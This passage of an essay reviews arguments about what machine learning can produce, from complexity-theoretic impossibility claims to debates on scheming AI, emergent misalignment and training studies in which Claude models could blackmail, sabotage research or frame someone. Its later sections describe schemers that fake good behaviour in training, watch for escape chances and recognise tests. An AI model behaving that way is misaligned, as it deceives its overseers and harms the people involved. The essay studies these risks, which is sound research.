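*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the far broader claim to have proved that no feasible learning method can produce human-like AI. The argument does not depend on gradients or landscapes, and is meant to cover every method anyone could invent.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has examples of situations and of what people do in them. A string of n bits describes each situation. Dr Ingenia's data have no errors, and a program that behaves in a human-like way is guaranteed to exist within a given size limit. The standard for success is very low. With some reasonable probability, Dr Ingenia must find a program that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. ("Slightly" means by a margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.)

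The proof then goes as follows:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, one can draw examples that pair an n-bit input with a one-bit answer. Either some small, fast program predicts every answer, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
2. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.
3. Suppose that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task exists. Run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating inputs as situations and answers as behaviours.
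4. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect one must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect one.
5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts step 2. The fast method therefore cannot exist.

The contradiction relies on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, even randomized ones. This assumption is unproved, but few computer scientists would object to it.

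Van Rooij and colleagues argue that human-level AI cannot be inevitable, as some claim. They describe present systems as "decoys" that differ from people in exponentially many situations, and they apply the same reasoning to single capacities such as language and problem-solving. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI.

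### Whose behaviour the proof is about

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in step 3. Dr Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof runs the method on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any source that a fast program could simulate. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on those examples, in which case there is no contradiction.

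Nothing else in the proof refers to people either. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of ImageNet photographs" leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would also show that no feasible method can learn to classify ImageNet, which networks have done since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

One can defend the theorem as a statement about methods that must work on every possible source of data. But researchers have known since the 1980s that, under similar assumptions, no fast method can learn everything a fast program can compute. The no-free-lunch theorem makes a related point about averages over all tasks. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of applying such general results to human behaviour to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type can be. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players mostly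 follow the rules, and people seldom write random strings of letters.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some part of it that is provably hard to learn. One candidate is people carrying out algorithms, since some algorithms are extremely hard to infer from their results. But people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and their notes may make the learning problem much easier. For example, if a person works out the parity of a secret subset of 30 bits, a network trained only on the final answers has the same task on which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' networks failed, but the task becomes easy if the data include the person's running total.

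Guerzhoy adds that a proof would have to deal with inductive biases. Convolutional networks learn photographs well because their structure suits photographs, and nobody has ruled out an architecture that suits human behaviour equally well.

Even without this flaw, the theorem describes only how the resources needed grow as situations get longer, not how much any particular length requires. It therefore cannot show that situations of the size people deal with would require too many resources, or that a given system must be a poor imitation.

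Guerzhoy's reply shows that the theorem does not establish its conclusion about human-like AI. The reply does not show that learning can produce human-level AI, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved such AI is inevitable.

### Whether training is only curve fitting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Dana Mackenzie distinguish three kinds of question: what to expect after seeing something, what would happen if one did something, and what would have happened if things had been different. Fitting a curve to observations answers only the first kind.

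Suppose two switches are always in the same position, and each is up half the time. The first switch may move the second, or the second may move the first. If someone holds the first switch up, the second will be up every time in the first case and half the time in the second. Records of the undisturbed switches look the same in both cases, so a given network has the same loss on them whichever case is true. More data of this kind or a better optimizer would not help the network learn which switch moves the other.

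This is a real limit. No learner, including a person who can only watch, can answer causal questions from passive observation without further assumptions. The limit does not apply to a system that can push the switch, or to one that trains on reports by people who did. Internet text includes many accounts of experiments, so a language model's training data are not passive observations in the relevant sense. The argument does not establish whether a model uses these accounts well.

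François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, high skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. Chollet has also argued that a deep network is a smooth curve through its training examples and is therefore reliable only near them.

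One can prove part of this argument for some networks. An ordinary ReLU network trained to compute x² for x between −1 and 1 has finitely many neurons, so whatever its weights, its output is a straight line once x is large enough, and the error there grows without limit.

But the limit applies to a network that answers in one pass. Wei's 321-weight network learned by literal curve fitting, since its loss was the squared difference between the predicted and the correct next state of the grid. After each step, the system rounds the result to whole numbers and applies the network again. It can multiply numbers hundreds of times longer than those in training because multiplications of any length use the same small steps. "Curve fitting" describes how the network learned a step, but we can infer much less from it about what a system can compute by repeating that step. Language models also work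 in many steps when they write out their reasoning.

By late 2026, AI systems had done things that a broad version of the argument would seem to rule out. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an internal OpenAI model solved the problem on 20 May 2026. It found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+c) for some fixed c > 0. In a comment published by OpenAI, the mathematician Noga Alon calls this answer surprising and the use of algebraic number theory clever. The noze article mainly covers a later release of the same kind, with twelve main results whose proofs anyone can check by computer in the proof language Lean.

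The training data could not have contained the solution to Erdős's problem, because nobody had found it. If the model solved it by interpolating between known techniques, then interpolation can settle a question that experts had worked on for 80 years, and we can no longer infer what a model cannot do from the claim that it only interpolates.

The proofs don't refute the more careful arguments. They don't involve learning about causes from passive data, so they don't test Pearl's limit. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a system needs to learn something new, and a system that proves hard theorems could still need far more experience than a person does. But this definition is about efficiency and sets no upper limit on the skills that training can produce.

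*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence. Its reason is that guarantees about machine learning assume that new data resemble the training data statistically, while complex systems such as human societies keep changing in ways that break this assumption. Many guarantees do make this assumption, including the bound in the section on perfect fits, which assumes random examples from one fixed source. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a machine will fail. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, and they do it well enough to count as intelligent.

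The paper also argues that intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically. But training does not require a mathematical model of the ability being trained, as networks that recognise dogs show. The paper concedes that the weaknesses of AI benchmarks are not evidence that general intelligence is impossible.

### What a limit has to specify

The parity result is convincing because its scope is explicit. The inputs are random strings, the target is the parity of a random subset, the training signal is the final answer alone, and the learner uses averaged gradients for a limited number of steps. The result holds for every architecture, while most limits, like the one on ReLU networks and x², hold only for a particular kind.

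Changing any of the other conditions can remove the limit. With 10 bits there are only 1,024 parity functions, so a modest budget is enough. With labels for the intermediate steps, a network can learn parity even on 30 bits. A claim that training cannot produce some ability therefore has to specify the architecture, the data distribution, the training signal and the budget. If it leaves one unspecified, someone may produce the ability by changing that condition, as Bai and colleagues did when they added the running sum to the loss.

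*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that nobody can call a system generally capable, or deny that it is, without specifying the task distribution, meaning which tasks matter and how often they occur. It supports this with a short theorem that the lowest average score over all possible mixtures of tasks equals the score on the worst task. For example, if a system succeeds 99% of the time on nine tasks and 5% of the time on a tenth, its average is 89.6% when all ten are equally common and 5% when only the tenth comes up.

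For predictions about future AI, the budget and the training signal are probably the hardest to hold constant, because developers keep changing both. Some limits hold regardless of such changes. For example, if messages are encrypted with secret random keys as long as the text, and each key is used only once, no amount of training on the encrypted messages will reveal their contents. But people without the keys cannot read them either, so limits this general do not imply that machines will fall short of people.

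## Arguments about the goals that training produces

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to collect the coin, which was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the network learned to go right instead. As long as the coin stays there, both behaviors earn the same reward, so the reward does not show which one the network has learned.

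Two goals that lead to the same behaviour on all the training data have the same loss, just as weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both gave zero loss in the two-input model from an earlier section. Anyone who wants to predict goals from the geometry of training therefore has to argue about which of several equally low points training will reach.

The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix, since moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the network go for it. The arguments in this section are mostly about a harder case, in which a system's motive would lead it to behave well in every test.

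### Good behaviour from different motives

In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses an analogy from Ajeya Cotra in which a child inherits a large company and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help (saints), some want to please the child (sycophants), and some want control of the company for their own purposes (schemers). A capable schemer behaves like a saint until the job is secure.

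In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model would behave like a well-intentioned one throughout training, so Hubinger concludes that the inductive bias of training must determine which of the two training produces. Hubinger illustrates this with a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. The classifier could learn to classify by colour or by shape, and swapping the colours shows that it learned colour.

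Hubinger considered two accounts of the bias. In the first, the result depends heavily on the path of training, so the likelihood of a schemer depends on how many steps lead to one and how much each step improves performance. The 100 copies of BERT support this account because they ended up with different strategies. In the second account, all runs end at roughly the same simple solution, so only the properties of the finished models matter. Grokking supports this account, as does evidence that SGD reaches particular solutions about as often as random sampling of weights would. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the second account.

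On the first account, there are two obstacles to training producing a schemer. Carlsmith points out that SGD changes a model in small steps, so turning some other model into a schemer would take a series of small changes that each improve performance. Also, until a model understands that it is in training, it has no strategic reason to behave well, so training works against any schemer-like goal that lowers its reward.

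### The counting argument

Carlsmith's basic reason for concern has two steps:

1. Performing well in training may be a good way to gain power later.
2. If it is, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to perform well in training for that reason, whereas only a few specific goals would do so without scheming.

In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model will be a schemer if it has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained by ordinary methods.

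Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalise. One of their examples is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million four-digit addition problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that fits the training problems can give any of these answers to each of the other 99,999,008, and almost no such function gets even half of those right. By this count, the network should fail on new problems, yet networks trained this way do generalise.

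Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. These probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if the only two outcomes are "the model schemes" and "the model does not scheme", each gets 50%.

In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger and others replied that this parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights. They argued that training selects weights, and that a simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one.

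Counting programs can give the opposite result from counting functions. Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits, and the computer ignores any bits after the part it needs. A general rule for some task takes 20 bits, which leaves 80 free, so 2^80 programs compute it. A lookup table takes 60 bits, and the training data fix 50 of them, so 1,024 tables fit the data. Since there is only one rule, a count of functions favours memorising. But each table leaves only 40 bits free, so all the tables together have 2^50 programs, and the rule has about a billion times as many.

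Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalise, and the parody no longer works. But this does not show that schemers would win the same count. Say that specifying the intended goal takes a bits. A schemer can have random values there, because almost any goal will do, but it needs b extra bits for the reasoning that leads from its goal to good behaviour in training. Schemers then outnumber the other models by a factor of

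2^(a − b).

With a = 15 and b = 5, there are 1,024 schemers for every model with the intended goal, and swapping the two values reverses this ratio. The counting argument alone does not determine a or b.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate is 25%, although the two estimates do not assume exactly the same conditions. In this toy count, changing a − b by less than nine bits is enough to get from 25% to 0.1%, and no informal argument about networks with billions of weights is accurate enough to rule out an error of that size.

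Networks' ability to generalise is also weaker evidence against scheming than Belrose and Pope suggest. A network that has memorised its training data fails on new examples of the same kind, but a schemer would succeed on them, so testing on such examples can't distinguish a schemer from a well-intentioned model.

Both sides' arguments depend on what share of the weight settings that perform well in training are schemers. Measuring this share would require weighting each setting by how likely training is to start near it, and correcting for any preference SGD adds. The counting argument works only if the share is substantial, and Belrose and Pope's argument works only if it is tiny. In the debate that followed, Hubinger and a critic agreed that nobody understands the weight space of networks well enough to measure it. The volume measurements described earlier covered only small networks,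 where the researchers could recognise a bad fit by its test accuracy, and nobody has a comparable test for schemers.

### Simplicity and speed

A related argument holds that training favours schemers because their goals can be simpler. Almost any goal can motivate scheming, so SGD can produce a schemer with a very simple one, while a model that is honest for honesty's sake needs a goal that involves honesty.

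Carlsmith estimates that leaving honesty out of a model's goal would save at most a millionth of the model's weights. He supposes that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million weights.

Whether that is negligible depends on why simplicity matters. If simple goals help because they free up weights for other work, saving a millionth of the model is negligible. If they help because simple solutions fill more of the weight space, the number of weights saved matters, not their share of the model. If each extra constraint halved the volume, 20 constraints would give odds of about a million to one against the more complex goal.

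Carlsmith's second objection is stronger. A schemer has to understand honesty to behave honestly in training, so it saves only the link between that concept and its goal. Someone who understands both pleasure and *wabi-sabi* (a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty) probably needs no more brainpower to pursue *wabi-sabi* than pleasure, even though *wabi-sabi* is harder to explain. This suggests that a is small in the toy count, but nobody knows how small.

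The speed argument favours non-schemers because a schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether it has a chance to escape. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a schemer's simpler goal. Engineers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, or by making real opportunities harder to tell from traps.

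A standard Transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token whatever its weights are. A schemer's extra reasoning is therefore a disadvantage only if it uses layers or tokens that the task needs. For easy tasks, the disadvantage could be close to zero.

Belrose and Pope list biases that they think count against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to carry out. This argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over many tokens. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must switch from good behaviour to bad on subtle cues. Language models can learn abrupt switches when the data require them, as when a single "not" reverses the right answer. But training never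 rewards the switch from good behaviour to bad, so this bias may well count against schemers, though its strength in such a case is unknown.

### Whether there is a goal to count

The counting and simplicity arguments are easiest to state for a model that stores its goal separately, so that one could replace the goal without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such models, because a network that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of knowledge that it never uses for its actual task. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and a "goal" is a convenient summary of its behaviour.

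Belrose and Pope compare the belief in exact inner goals to a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but nearly every small black dot in its pond is a fly. Evolution cannot have selected for snapping at flies rather than at dots, because both feed the frog equally well. Belrose and Pope reply that there doesn't have to be a fact about which one the frog is after, and that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

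This is a good reason not to count goals as if they were separate items. Carlsmith also allows for "messy" goals made of many overlapping habits, and takes them as a reason to doubt some arguments for scheming. But how a system behaves in new situations still matters, whatever we call the thing that guides it. If someone released lead pellets near the frog, it would matter a great deal whether the frog snaps at dots. An AI system may likewise meet situations unlike any in its training.

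### Bad advice, narrow and general

Researchers have compared the geometry of competing solutions in one case that resembles a choice between goals. Betley and colleagues had found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored", an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before this finding was published had not expected it. Turner and colleagues made new datasets that had the same effect, including one of bad medical advice.

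A model can fit the medical dataset in at least two ways: by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both can reach a low loss, since all the training questions are medical. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that the general solution reached a lower loss for the same size of weight change and was more stable when they disturbed the weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize this result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach.

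The linear model from the section on perfect fits shows why the size of the change matters. Let n be the change that affects only medical answers and g the change that affects all answers. Suppose the tendency to give bad medical advice is n + 2g and must reach 5 to fit the data. Starting from n = 0 and g = 0, gradient descent ends at n = 1 and g = 2, the smallest change that fits the data. The general change then contributes four of the five units, and those four also affect answers about money or cooking, although no training example mentioned those topics.

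This result comes closer to measuring inductive bias than anything in the debate about schemers. It also shows that the less specific solution can be the easier one. But these models are not schemers, because their bad behaviour shows up in ordinary tests. The result also does not explain why the general change has more effect for its size, which presumably depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

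Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for other solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. Some schedules raised the rate repeatedly, which could move the weights into a different minimum. None of the runs produced a model that behaved clearly better in general at a similar or lower training loss, and in most experiments, models with lower loss were more misaligned. The researchers cannot tell whether the runs reached the same minimum or several with the same problem.

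They also fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The answers with the worst votes caused more misalignment, but even those with the best votes caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training, rather than from anything bad in the data.

The general solution is also less general than its name suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took six models with 14 to 32 billion weights and measured, before fine-tuning, how far 822 test questions were from the training data in the models' internal activity. Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers afterwards. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. (These figures come from averages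 over groups of up to 20 questions, so single answers are harder to predict.)

The format of the data also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues kept the content but changed the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared the directions in internal activity associated with misalignment. In an OLMo model, the directions after medical and financial training were similar (cosine 0.77), but those after medical training and training on insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). So different datasets lead to different broad solutions rather than to a single change that makes a model bad at everything.

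Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers about how long the effect lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but most of the apparent correction came from a difference in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the reason for the broad generalisation as an open question.

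### How good behaviour generalises

If bad advice in one area can make a model worse in general, good examples in one area might have the opposite effect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it did any of these things.

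| Extra training | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 15% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with the AI also discussing its values | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas | about 1% |

The AI behaves well in every example in the second and third rows, so the difference between 15% and 3% comes from the reasons it gives. The advice data worked with a small fraction of the tokens, even though in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Its success depended on the quality of the answers, since the rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act).

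Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests also made the tests less informative about behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers say they do not fully understand why such documents work better than the same content written as conversations.

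Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that what a model learns before alignment training can determine what it learns from that training. They trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models adopted different values depending on the documents. Similarly, in the linear model, the starting weights determined which of the perfect fits training reached.

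These successes do not mean the problem is solved. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its training tasks when this earns reward. They also cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover. They found their best datasets by trying many variants, some of which barely helped.

### Studying the data instead

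In all these experiments, changing the training data changed how models behaved in situations very unlike those data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that AI alignment therefore needs a science of how data shape a network. Most alignment methods, including training on human preferences, work by changing the data a model learns from. The data determine the loss landscape, which guides training. Training builds the model's internal structure, and this structure determines what the model does in new situations. Engineers control the data and care about how the model behaves in those situations, but they understand little about the steps in between.

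They illustrate the danger with singular learning theory. Suppose a misaligned solution is simpler than an aligned one and so has a lower local learning coefficient (LLC). If the two behave identically on the training data, the theory's formula for a Bayesian learner gives the simple solution a higher probability, and more data of the same kind increase the odds in its favour. With a difference of 2 in the LLC, those odds are a million to one after 1,000 examples and a trillion to one after a million. Now suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 1 on 2% of the examples, as it might be in CoinRun if the coin were sometimes moved. The complex solution then becomes more probable after about 650 examples.

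For SGD, this is only an analogy. Nobody has measured the LLC for an aligned and a misaligned version of a language model, so the claim that the aligned one is more complex is an assumption. Carlsmith's point about existing concepts is a reason to doubt it. Still, the formula explains why a few well-chosen examples can achieve more than a large amount of ordinary data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that a full understanding of the links may be unnecessary or unattainable, but think it would be reckless to rely on trial and error with powerful systems.

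Schemers are the hardest case for this approach. A schemer behaves differently from a well-intentioned model only when it expects to get away with bad behaviour. If it can recognise every test, the two models have the same loss on all the data anyone can give them, and only the unmeasured difference in their complexity can determine which one training produces. Engineers would have to build tests that a schemer mistakes for real opportunities, or find evidence of its motive inside the network.
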